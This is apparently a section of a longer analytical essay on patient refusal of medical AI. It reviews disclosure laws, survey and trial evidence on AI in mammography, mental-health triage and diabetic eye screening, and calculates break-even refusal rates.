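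Explaining how an AI works seems to help less than reporting how well it works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with a bonus for accuracy. Some saw graphs of how a model weighed each factor before deciding whether to use its forecasts. About 64% of them chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles raised the share choosing the model from 51% to 74%, much as in the earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

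Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed well over a thousand participants to detect an effect as small as the graphs seemed to have. They didn't check whether participants had studied the graphs, and bicycle rentals are easy to guess at. A patient deciding about surgery might pay more attention to an explanation but also find it harder to follow.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average improvement across 89 measured effects was 0.23 standard deviations, about the size of the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found (0.21). In theory, a typical measure could therefore cancel that aversion. But the improvement may come mostly from people who were already nearly willing to use AI, with no change among the firmest refusers.

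The most effective measures, with an effect of 0.55, changed the setting in which people encountered the algorithm. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two in particular: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither involves telling people how accurate the AI is, so both would work just as well for a bad AI as for a good one, and could persuade people to use an AI they had good reason to refuse.

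### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, this duty falls on the company that provides the system, and it doesn't apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says companies should read this exception narrowly, because it deprives people of information. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

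This duty covers a health chatbot but probably not Doctor M, since a patient whose doctor consults an AI never interacts with it directly. The guidelines that the Commission published in July 2026 are not specific to healthcare (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*). From December 2027, a separate part of the Act will require employers and lenders to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

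When health facilities and doctors' offices in California use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health, a law in force since January 2025 requires them to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay on the screen throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. A second law, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed clinician is giving the advice.

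Because reviewed messages are exempt, patients see the notice only when no clinician has checked the text. The notice therefore identifies the messages that most deserve caution, but it never comes with the reassurance that a doctor approved what the AI wrote. The instructions for reaching a human may make up for some of this, because a worried patient learns of a safe alternative when she might be looking for one.

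Texas law comes closer to covering Doctor M. Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records it creates and tell their patients that they use it. Since January 2026, a second law has required healthcare providers who use an AI system in a service or treatment to disclose it by the day they first provide that service or treatment. In an emergency, they may disclose it later, as soon as reasonably possible.

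All these laws require providers to tell people that AI is involved, which made people in the experiments less willing to use the service. The laws mostly let providers choose whether to mention accuracy or oversight, although mentioning these made people more willing. Providers with good accuracy figures have an incentive to publish them. Requiring figures from everyone would also reveal the bad ones, and some of the resulting refusals would be reasonable.

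The laws also barely cover unregulated alternatives. California's clinic rule, for instance, does not apply to an untrained healer with no clinic or licence, who can look up a customer's symptoms on a chatbot and pass off the answer as his own. A patient who left a clinic because of its AI notice could then unknowingly take an AI's advice.

### Hiding AI and being found out

If the AI label puts people off, a provider may be tempted to leave it out. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, which compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to patients' questions on an online forum, found that concealing the use of AI can raise ratings. Readers rated ChatGPT's replies higher for both empathy and quality, but they also gave higher empathy ratings to any reply they believed came from a physician. The highest ratings went to replies that ChatGPT wrote and the researchers credited to a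 physician.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence on how people react when they later learn that AI was used. It reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work, including professors, managers and investment funds. Participants trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. But in the last experiment, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

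Patients are perhaps most likely to find out that AI was used after something has gone wrong. Cambridge Judge Business School describes two studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues on public reactions to hospitals injuring patients. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. The reaction was milder when the doctor had worked closely with the AI and weighed its output against an independent assessment. The hospitals in these studies had not necessarily hidden their use of AI, so a hospital that had hidden it might face a worse reaction.

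Suppose the invented clinic discloses its chatbot and 4% of patients leave for the untrained healer. Serious harms are still 2 per 10,000 patients lower than with the nurses. If the clinic hides the chatbot, nobody leaves and harms are 10 lower. Then a newspaper finds out, 15% leave, and harms are 20 higher than with the nurses from then on. Over ten years, hiding the chatbot would be safer than disclosing it only if the secret lasted more than about seven years and four months.

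If only 6% left on discovery, the clinic would need to keep the secret for just over three years. The experiments don't provide this percentage, and a clinic can't survey its patients about it without revealing the secret. Discovery may also change where people go. A patient who dislikes the chatbot might still see a nurse at the same clinic, but one who learns that the clinic deceived her may not trust its nurse either. Losing the nurse, the safest alternative, would raise L, the added harm for each person who leaves.

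## Surveys of who would refuse, and what they say they would do

Before a clinic introduces a chatbot, it can survey patients on whether they would accept it. Surveys are the cheapest way to estimate the refusal rate in advance, and they show which groups object most, but they provide much less information about where refusers would go.

### Choosing between imaginary screening programmes

In Australia's free breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third settles disagreements. Radiologists are scarce worldwide, so an AI that did some of the reading would help, as long as women still came for screening. Pearce, Carter and colleagues measured how women's preferences depend on what the AI does (*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, 2025).

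They recruited 802 Australians aged 40 to 74, all but one of them women, and asked them to imagine that the national programme was introducing AI. Each question in this discrete choice experiment, which works like the conjoint experiment on hiring systems, presented two invented programmes that varied in six ways: the AI's role, how many radiologists it outperformed, who owned it, how well its training data represented women, how the programme used patients' data, and how long results took. Everyone answered ten questions, two of which checked whether they were paying attention. When one programme was plainly better, 91% chose it, and when a question was repeated, 74% gave the same answer.

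From these choices the researchers estimated a weight for each feature. A programme's appeal is the sum of its weights. If D is the difference in appeal between two programmes, the chance that someone picks the more appealing one is:

1 / (1 + e^(−D))

When D, the difference in appeal between two programmes, is zero, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. In the baseline programme, two specialists could both see the AI's results. Replacing one specialist with the AI lowered a programme's appeal by 0.30, so about 57% of people would choose the baseline over it if everything else were equal. Using the AI for triage, so that specialists examine only the mammograms it doesn't rate very low risk, lowered appeal by 0.63, and 65% would choose the baseline. Relying on AI alone lowered appeal by 1.15, and 76% would choose the baseline.

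Ownership mattered about as much. An AI owned by a foreign company that profits from it was 0.84 less appealing than one owned by the Australian health department. How the programme used patients' data made no detectable difference, although data was the main worry among the New York patients Lawrence and colleagues asked about AI scribes. The Australian options mentioned only direct care and uses of de-identified data, which are milder than a company holding a recording of a conversation.

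Each extra day of waiting for results had a weight of −0.03, so the other weights can be converted into days. On average, people would accept AI in place of one specialist if results came 10 days sooner, triage by AI if they came 21 days sooner, and AI alone if they came 39 days sooner. Results currently take about 14 days, so faster results could not make up for the objection to triage or to AI alone. Greater accuracy could make up for only about half of the objection to AI alone, since moving from an AI better than 75% of radiologists to one better than all of them added about 0.55.

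### Three kinds of respondent

Pearce and colleagues then used a model that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of choice, and three groups fitted the data best. The third column of the table is derived from the weights they published for each group.

| Group | Share of sample | Would choose two specialists with AI over AI alone | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 40% | 52% | More likely to have had screening before |
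| Averse to AI | 42% | 95% | More afraid of AI, and least likely to have had screening before |
| Concerned about AI | 18% | Almost all | Older, and strongly opposed to foreign ownership |

The accuracy-first group hardly cared whether a human was involved, as long as the AI was good. This fits the argument by Longoni and colleagues that a good enough record can make up for automation. The same improvement in accuracy would offset only about a sixth of the averse group's objection to AI alone. But this group objected much less if one specialist remained. Only about 60% of them would choose two specialists with AI over one specialist and an AI, so keeping one human reader would probably retain far more of these women than a better algorithm.

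The estimates for the concerned group are too imprecise to take literally. For example, they imply that these women prefer a less accurate AI. The group more clearly dislikes foreign ownership, which a government could address by building or buying its own system.

The averse group were the most likely to say they would stay away if AI were introduced. They were also the least likely to have attended before, and age doesn't explain this, because they were about as old as the accuracy-first group. Some of the strongest resistance therefore comes from women who weren't attending anyway, so AI can't drive them away. Their objections still matter to a programme that hopes to recruit them.

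### What the predicted losses compare

After each choice, respondents also said whether they would attend screening if the programme they had picked went ahead. About 57% always said yes and 12% always said no. Every programme on offer used AI, and some of the women who always said no might not attend any programme, so the 12% doesn't measure how many people AI would drive away.

Pearce and colleagues made separate predictions for the 531 people who had attended screening before:

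- Uptake would be 5.3% lower if AI replaced one of the two readers than if it assisted both.
- It would be 21.9% lower if AI arrived at its current accuracy than if it arrived once it was better than all radiologists.
- It would be 18.1% higher with a local algorithm that represented all women than with a foreign one that represented most.

All three predictions compare one AI programme with another. The paper's abstract says that introducing AI against the community's preferences could cut participation by up to 22%. That is the predicted gap between an AI that outperforms 62% of radiologists and a hypothetical one that outperforms every radiologist. It is not the loss from introducing AI, because nobody in the experiment could choose the present service, in which two humans read the mammogram without AI.

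The 62% figure comes from a 2019 study, so it is probably too low for current systems. It is also below 75%, the lowest level respondents considered, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

The predictions may also reflect which programme women prefer more than whether they would attend. Pearce and colleagues calculated uptake from the weights, which come from questions where everyone had to pick a programme. By the formula above, the accuracy gap alone would lead about 70% of people to choose the better AI over the current one. That is 20 percentage points more than an even split, close to the predicted loss of 21.9%. But a woman can strongly prefer the better AI and still attend if the clinic offers only the current one.

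### How many refusals screening could withstand

The survey told respondents that for every 10,000 women who have screening, about 60 learn they have breast cancer. Another eight or nine whose mammograms looked clear learn they have it within two years, either because the readers missed the cancer or because it was aggressive. We can use these numbers to roughly calculate the break-even point for replacing the present service with an AI-mediated one.

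Suppose the AI found all of those extra cancers and every woman who refused it went unscreened. G would then be about 8.5 more cancers found per 10,000 women who stay, and L would be 60 fewer found per 10,000 who refuse. The break-even refusal rate would be 8.5/(8.5 + 60), or about 12%. If the AI found half of the extra cancers, the rate would be under 7%.

This counts cancers found at screening, not lives saved, and a woman who stays away may still notice a lump and get treatment later. Attendance matters so much here because the human service already finds most of the cancers. A better reader can add little, while each woman who leaves gives up nearly everything that screening offers.

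Neither the 5.3% nor the 21.9% can be compared with these thresholds, because the thresholds apply to the share of women who would attend today's service but refuse an AI one. Pearce and colleagues also point out that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening, and that survey answers may differ from what people would do.

### AI alone or AI with a clinician

Much of the apparent disagreement between polls about whether people accept AI in medicine comes from how the questions describe the clinician's role. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 518 patients who had come for mammograms at UT Southwestern. Most wanted AI as a second reader and very few would accept it reading the images alone, as in the centre's survey of 924 patients.

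In 2024, McGhee, Barrett and colleagues surveyed 226 people awaiting CT or MRI scans in Alabama about AI (*Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 2025). Two-thirds would not accept a screening scan that only an AI had assessed. Yet 71% wanted AI applied to their images if there was strong evidence that it improves care, and 86% wanted it if it could find diseases that would otherwise go unnoticed.

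National polls show a similar pattern. In the June 2026 survey that Yam and colleagues drew on, the Pew Research Center also asked American adults how they would feel if their provider "relied on" AI for their diagnosis and treatment. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. Five months later, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a Gallup poll in which over half of adults were comfortable with AI making these decisions, as long as a clinician could review and override them.

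| What the question described | Share in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone reads a mammogram | 4.4% | Ozcan and colleagues |
| AI is a second reader of a mammogram | 71% | Ozcan and colleagues |
| AI alone assesses a screening scan | 15% | McGhee and colleagues |
| AI, with strong evidence that it improves care, assesses a scan | 71% | McGhee and colleagues |
| A provider relies on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 30% | *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* |
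| AI makes these decisions and a clinician can override them | Over half | Vaidya |

The Pew and Gallup polls also differ in date and method, so wording may not explain the whole gap between them. The mammogram comparison has less of this problem because the same patients answered both parts.

People's willingness to accept AI also depends on the task. In the Pew survey, 78% were open to AI translating health information, and a third of them didn't need a human to check it. But 46% wanted no AI in insurance decisions, and only 5% supported AI making those decisions on its own. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* found that most adults would trust only a human to adjust their medicines or give emotional support. Doctronic's trial in Utah stays within that limit, since its AI can renew a prescription but can't change one.

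People can want the right to refuse medical AI without wanting to refuse it. In McGhee's study, 91% of patients thought people should be able to opt out of medical AI even if their doctors believe it is helpful. Since 86% wanted AI that could find overlooked diseases, at least three-quarters must have wanted both the AI and the right to decline it. In the Pew survey, Yam and colleagues found that 63% of adults would like more say over whether AI is used in their care, while 21% were content with the say they had. Using the 91% or the 63% as a forecast of refusals would badly overestimate them.

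### Patients' comfort and doctors' guesses

In the Gallup poll, only 36% of primary care clinicians believed that their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of patients who were (Yesil, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, 2026). Headlines such as Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) suggest that these clinicians were reporting their own comfort, but they were guessing about their patients'.

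Asking doctors how many patients would refuse AI will probably give too high a number. A clinic that wrongly expects most patients to object might keep a nurse available, which would make refusal safer, or it might be tempted to hide its use of AI.

### Who is more resistant

Women are more wary than men in most of these surveys. In Pew's survey, 24% of women and 36% of men were comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment. Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026), in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, surveyed 162 patients at a London hospital group and found women more opposed to dealing with an AI instead of a doctor. Women were also less comfortable across the board in a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to hospitals, described in *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*. If the pattern holds, breast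 screening is one of the harder places to introduce AI.

Income makes an even larger difference. Pew found that 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Lower-income adults were also more likely to expect AI to make patients' outcomes worse (41%) than better (25%), while 26% of higher-income adults expected worse outcomes and 55% expected better ones. In Alabama, 82% of patients with household incomes above $120,000 wanted AI backed by strong evidence, compared with 57% of those below $30,000, though the poorest group had only 35 people. Ozcan and colleagues found no significant link between income and accepting AI, but over 40% of their patients had household incomes above $100,000.

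This pattern is bad for safety because poorer patients also have fewer licensed alternatives. L is therefore probably higher for people who refuse than for the average patient, and a clinic that estimated L from all its patients would set its break-even rate too high.

Patients with more than a college degree had about twice the odds of agreeing to let AI read their mammogram, and so did patients who said they knew more about AI.

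The evidence on race and ethnicity is less consistent. In Texas, Black patients had about 60% lower odds than White patients of agreeing to AI reading their mammogram, and Black and Hispanic patients were much more worried about bias. These comparisons don't adjust for education or income. In London, Maclean and colleagues found no difference in attitudes by ethnicity, but with only 30 Black and 16 Asian respondents they could have missed one. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of Americans, found that only one in four were comfortable with AI and suggests that opinion may not divide along the usual lines.

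More resistance doesn't always mean more demand for disclosure. In a Pew Research Center table, 86% of White adults wanted their provider to tell them if AI helped make a diagnosis, compared with 72% of Hispanic and 64% of Black adults. White adults were also the most likely to say that they had little or no say (60%, compared with 43% of Black adults), which doesn't fit well with the possible explanation that some people see little point in being told about something they can't change.

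Survey results on age are contradictory. Wolters Kluwer found people over 55 less comfortable with AI, and Pearce's concerned group was older than the rest. But in Pew's survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to make outcomes worse, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. The figure for adults under 30 was 29% in 2022. Neither Ozcan nor Maclean found that age affected acceptance. These surveys give little support for keeping a clinic's nurse only for elderly patients on the assumption that younger people like technology.

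### Whether resistance is growing

Some surveys suggest that people are becoming less open to AI in their care even as AI improves. A survey by Ohio State University's medical centre found that the share of Americans open to it fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*. In an earlier Pew survey, reported by IT-Online in 2023, 39% of adults were comfortable with their provider relying on AI and 60% were uncomfortable. In 2026, 30% were comfortable and 60% were still uncomfortable. The other 10% said they weren't sure, an answer the earlier survey may not have offered.

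Gallup, by contrast, found that patients were growing more comfortable with AI. Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion in experiments had faded over time. The trend probably depends on whether a question makes people think of a tool that helps a doctor or one that replaces them.

### Where refusers say they would go

Pearce's respondents could say that they wouldn't attend, but the survey didn't ask what they would do instead. A woman who answered no might skip screening, pay for a private mammogram that a radiologist reads, or visit a healer who claims to detect tumours by touch. The questionnaires in Alabama and London didn't ask about alternatives either. These surveys therefore help to estimate r, but they don't measure what people would do instead, including turning to alternative medicine, which determines L.

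The Texas survey comes closest, because it asked patients what they would want after a worrying result. If an AI flagged their mammogram, 89% would want a radiologist to review it before they booked a follow-up. If a radiologist flagged it, 51% would want an AI to check. If the two disagreed, 93% would have further tests on the AI's warning and 94% on the radiologist's. So most of these patients would turn to a radiologist at the same clinic, which is the safest alternative, and would act on the AI's warning even though they didn't want it working alone.

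Where people go after refusing an AI service may depend on whom they distrust. A patient who distrusts AI companies but trusts her doctor can turn to her doctor, while one who also distrusts doctors may prefer somebody outside medicine. In Pew's survey, at least half of adults had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies and the government would handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25% for doctors. That quarter may include many of the people most likely to end up with an unregulated alternative, but Pew asked about doctors' handling of AI, not about trust in medicine generally. A survey could test this by measuring mistrust of medicine and asking everyone who refuses an AI service what they would use instead.

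Some patients who refuse their clinic's regulator-approved AI might take advice from one that no regulator has examined. Some people already use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, and in the Ohio State survey, 62% of participants reported using AI to understand their symptoms before deciding whether to seek care (Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, 2026).

People who use unregulated alternatives are also hard to survey. The studies in Texas, Alabama and London surveyed patients who had already come to a hospital, so they missed anyone who stayed away. In Texas, only 15% of the women who had a mammogram during the study took part. Pew's panel is better because it is drawn from random home addresses, but Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights its results to match the population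 on traits such as age and education, but weighting can't fully correct for a reluctance to deal with institutions. If the people who avoid clinics also avoid pollsters, even a survey with the right questions would undercount the refusers who face the greatest harm.

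## What people do when AI enters a live service

In 2021 and 2022, 80,160 women came for mammograms at four Swedish sites that were testing AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), which gives interim results from the randomised MASAI trial, reports that 127 (0.2%) opted out. *Reporting Summary* (de Vries, 2025) reports that 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out of GEMINI, a study in the Scottish breast screening service. Pearce's Australian survey, by contrast, had predicted that uptake could vary by as much as 22% depending on the AI that a programme used.

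These are among the best figures on refusal because the women had something at stake and the researchers counted what the women did. But the figures cover only women who turned up, at clinics that made refusing easy.

### An easy way to say no

Women in the Swedish trial learned about it from their screening invitation and a text message reminder, both of which linked to a website with details. Anyone who objected could tell the staff at her mammogram, and radiologists then read her images without AI, as they had before the trial. Women who did not object took part, because the ethics authority had waived written consent.

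Refusing therefore took a short conversation, and the refuser kept the service she would have had anyway. L, the added harm per refuser, was zero. She gave up only the AI's help, which found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Even if all 127 women would otherwise have had that help, their refusals would have meant about 0.13 fewer cancers detected.

Accepting AI didn't require much of women either. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, one read the rest, and radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests. In the Scottish study, human readers did their usual work and saw the AI's result only if it flagged for recall a woman they had not recalled. The AI could prompt an extra look at a mammogram but didn't replace any human reading.

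In the Texas survey, most patients accepted AI as a second reader, but very few accepted it as the only reader. The Swedish and Scottish figures are consistent with patients accepting AI as a second reader, but neither study tested whether they would accept it as the only one.

Some women may also have objected without opting out. They had to click to see the details, which many people don't do. Opting out in Sweden also meant telling staff in person, and a New York physician in the study of AI scribes thought patients would be reluctant to do that.

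### Radiologists who refused

In Germany's PRAIM study, reported in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues' *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists at 12 sites could choose whether to read each mammogram with AI. They refused it far more often than patients did elsewhere. The sites told women that they used AI, and an ethics committee waived the consent requirement. The study lists 610 women, about 0.1%, who cancelled the process, but does not give their reasons.

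By contrast, neither radiologist used the AI for 201,079 of the 461,818 women in the analysis (44%). This may have had little to do with dislike of AI. The AI came with its own viewing software, which for part of the study couldn't enlarge all four images at once. Radiologists also found it easier to discuss a doubtful case when everyone had used the same software. According to Eisemann and colleagues, some used the AI software to read the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest.

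After adjusting for this habit, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.7 without it. At that rate, AI might have helped find about 200 more cancers among the women whose radiologists didn't use it. That is far more than could have been missed because patients opted out in Sweden, and these cancers would not show up in any count of patients who refused AI.

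### Women who stayed at home

The opt-out rates leave out any woman who read about AI in her invitation and stayed at home. Lång and colleagues write that few people invited for screening opted out, but they counted only women who attended. De Vries mentions the 0.5% opt-out rate as a reason to think that women's own choices barely skewed the sample. That is reasonable for women who attended, but the rate doesn't cover those who stayed at home.

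Randomisation doesn't help detect whether the mention of AI put women off screening. Every woman invited to the Swedish sites received the same information, and a computer assigned each mammogram to a group only after it was taken. If the mention of AI did put women off, it would have reduced both groups equally, and the comparison between them would look the same.

Attendance records could show whether women stayed away. Researchers would need to compare attendance at the trial sites before and during the study, ideally alongside similar sites that didn't mention AI. A before-and-after comparison alone would be hard to interpret in Sweden, because the trial began in April 2021, during the pandemic.

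EDITH, a much larger British trial, should at least show more about why women object. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres and planned enrolment from May 2026 to November 2028. The day of a woman's appointment determines whether her mammogram goes to two human readers, to a human reader followed by an AI that looks for missed cancers, or to an AI that decides whether one person or two should read it. In every group, at least two people make the final decision about cancer.

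The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives women more ways to refuse AI than the Swedish trial did. They can phone or email the screening centre, say so when they book, or tell staff at the appointment. Two human readers then examine the images without AI. If a woman changes her mind after the appointment, the AI may already have read her mammogram.

People in England can register a national opt-out that stops the health service from sharing their records for research and planning. In the trial, this keeps a woman's data out of the results, but AI may still read her mammogram unless she separately tells the centre that she objects. Some women who have opted out may not realise this.

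The EDITH team asks women who opt out to explain why, and plans to interview a small number of them. The trial's registry entry lists opt-out rates and reasons as outcomes, but not attendance. It dates from before enrolment began and contains no figures. Comparing the participating centres with the rest of the country might reveal women who stayed away, but comparing the trial's three groups wouldn't, since each centre runs all three and sends everyone the same information.

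### How many refusals these programmes could withstand

The Swedish results provide a measured gain for calculating the break-even refusal rate, G/(G + L). Lång and colleagues found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, so G is 1.0. If every woman who refuses gets no screening, L is the 5.1 cancers per 1,000 that human readers would have found, and the break-even rate is 1.0/6.1, or about 16%.

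The final results give a lower break-even rate of about 8%. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed women for two years to count interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Radiologists found 80.5% of all cancers, including interval cancers, at the screening visit with AI and 73.8% without it. For every 100 cancers among women who accept AI, screening therefore finds 6.7 more than it would without AI. For every 100 among women who refuse screening because of AI, 73.8 that would have been found without AI go undetected at screening. The gains and losses balance when about 8% of women refuse.

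| What counts as the gain | With AI | Without AI | Break-even refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women in Sweden (Lång and colleagues) | 6.1 | 5.1 | 16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women in Germany (Eisemann and colleagues) | 6.7 | 5.7 | 15% |
| Share of cancers found at screening in Sweden (Gommers and colleagues) | 80.5% | 73.8% | 8% |

The two Swedish figures differ because AI found many cancers that would not have surfaced within two years. The published rates imply that, over the whole trial, radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and about 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. But *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the interval cancer rate was only 0.21 per 1,000 lower with AI. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others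 may never have caused harm, and some may be due to chance. Sensitivity divides the cancers found at screening in each group by that group's own total, which limits how much the extra cancers raise it.

A stricter calculation would count only the fall in interval cancers, 0.21 per 1,000, as a benefit of AI. People who refuse screening forgo the detection of about five cancers per 1,000, so the break-even refusal rate would be about 4%. The trial's results are also consistent with no fall in interval cancers.

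The 16% break-even rate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the extra cancers found is 0.0 to 2.1 per 1,000, which gives a break-even rate between zero and about 29%.

All these figures assume that women who refuse have the same risk of cancer as women who stay, that no refuser has a mammogram elsewhere, and that AI brings no new women into screening. If women at high risk are the most likely to stay away, the true rate is lower. The figures also count cancers found, not deaths avoided, as does the estimate from the Australian survey.

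If 80 of every 100 invited women normally come, attendance would have to fall to about 74 to reach the 8% threshold and to about 67 to reach the 16% one. A national programme would probably notice falls that large. It could more easily miss a fall of the same size in one neighbourhood or among women with a particular first language, where the fall could still do more harm than the AI did good.

Programmes that use AI to save more labour might face more refusals. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had looked at the 57% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, the programme would still have found about 17% more cancers than human readers alone and recalled 15% fewer women. This programme looks better on accuracy and workload, but it would leave most women with a mammogram that only an AI had read, the option survey respondents liked least. A trial that still offered human reading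 and counted both opt-outs and attendance could show whether women would refuse AI-only reading.

### A chatbot that brought more people to therapy

In mammography, AI replaced some of radiologists' work for women who already came for screening. Other services have used AI to remove an obstacle that kept people away, and uptake has risen in those services.

NHS Talking Therapies is an English service for common mental health problems such as depression and anxiety, and people can refer themselves to it. Some local services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments* describes how the chatbot asks for contact details and eligibility information and has people fill in standard symptom questionnaires. The service receives the answers with the referral, and therapists still provide the treatment.

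*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) studied 129,400 patients. It compared 14 services that adopted a chatbot with 14 that didn't, according to C4TBH's summary. Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot, more than twice the rise in the others, according to The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*. They rose by 29% among ethnic minorities and by 179% among nonbinary people. The 179% rise probably started from a small number of people, so it is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

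Part of the attraction was that no human was involved. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in North West England, notes that people from gender minorities in Habicht's study valued being able to seek help without fear of judgement. Its own bisexual and gender-minority interviewees preferred self-referral to going through a family doctor for similar reasons.

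This seems to conflict with Lawrence's survey, in which many patients said they would censor themselves about mental health if an AI scribe were listening. The difference may be that a scribe adds a third party to a conversation with a doctor the patient already trusts, while the chatbot spares people from explaining themselves to a stranger.

The researchers didn't assign the chatbot at random, so services that adopted it may have been improving in other ways. Some of the people who developed and sell Limbic Access also co-wrote *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments*.

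A referral is only the start of treatment. Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, wrote a commentary on the study, which Wigmore summarises for her university. She says researchers still need to find out whether better access leads to good treatment and outcomes for everyone. If the number of therapists stays the same, more referrals could mean longer waits. The break-even calculation counts newcomers only for the benefit they receive.

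Even so, the rise in referrals is a net figure that already accounts for people who came to the website, disliked the chatbot and gave up.

### An eye examination without a second appointment

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. Many young patients skip them because they require a separate appointment, often in another place. The ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI that could do the examination during an ordinary visit to a diabetes clinic. A staff member photographs the eyes, and the software gives a diagnosis without a doctor checking it.

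Researchers randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to two groups. All 81 patients in the AI group completed the eye examination. The other group received a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why it mattered. Of the 82 patients analysed in that group, 18 (22%) completed an examination within six months.

The 100% is less surprising because these patients had already agreed to take part and were sitting in the clinic. A better measure of refusal is the six of 170 eligible patients who declined to join, though they may have objected to being in a study rather than to the AI. Some participants had also met the AI in an earlier study and may have been more comfortable with it. Still, very few patients turned down a diagnosis by AI alone when it saved them a trip, even though people in surveys mostly say they don't want one. Afterwards, 85% of the AI group said they would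 be likely to choose the AI again, compared with 57% who said the same of an eye specialist.

The trial also shows how much the break-even refusal rate depends on the reach of the human service. Suppose everyone who refuses the AI gets no eye examination. Someone who accepts is then 78 percentage points more likely to be examined than under the referral system, and someone who refuses is 22 points less likely. Refusal would have to exceed 78% before fewer young people had their eyes examined than under referral. In mammography, the human service misses far less, so much less refusal would cancel out the AI's benefit.

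An examination helps patients only if it is accurate and leads to treatment. The AI flagged 25 of the 81 patients. A retina specialist's review of the images found that the AI missed no one with eye disease and correctly cleared 78.9% of the healthy patients, which implies that about 10 of the 25 had the disease and about 15 were false alarms. Sixteen of the 25 saw an eye specialist within six months. In the other group, none of the 18 patients who saw a specialist had the disease, though about 10 of the whole group probably did if the disease was equally common there. So the AI found patients whom the referral system missed, but it also led to some unnecessary appointments.

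Of the 164 patients, 35 had never had an eye examination. Nearly two-thirds of these 35 were Black, compared with 28% of the others, and 83% had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 37%. Much of this gap reflected how recently they had developed diabetes. But the existing system had not reached these young people, and all those in the AI group had their eyes examined.

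Two larger studies found smaller increases. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025) reviewed both, along with ACCESS and three other studies, in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*. The six studies had 20,108 patients in all. At Johns Hopkins primary care clinics in 2021, 54.5% of adults with diabetes had an eye examination within a year at sites with the AI, compared with 40.3% at sites without it. These figures are for the clinics' patients as a whole, unlike the 100%, so they are closer to what a health system could expect. At a diabetes clinic for young people, completion rose from 49% before the AI to 95% with it.

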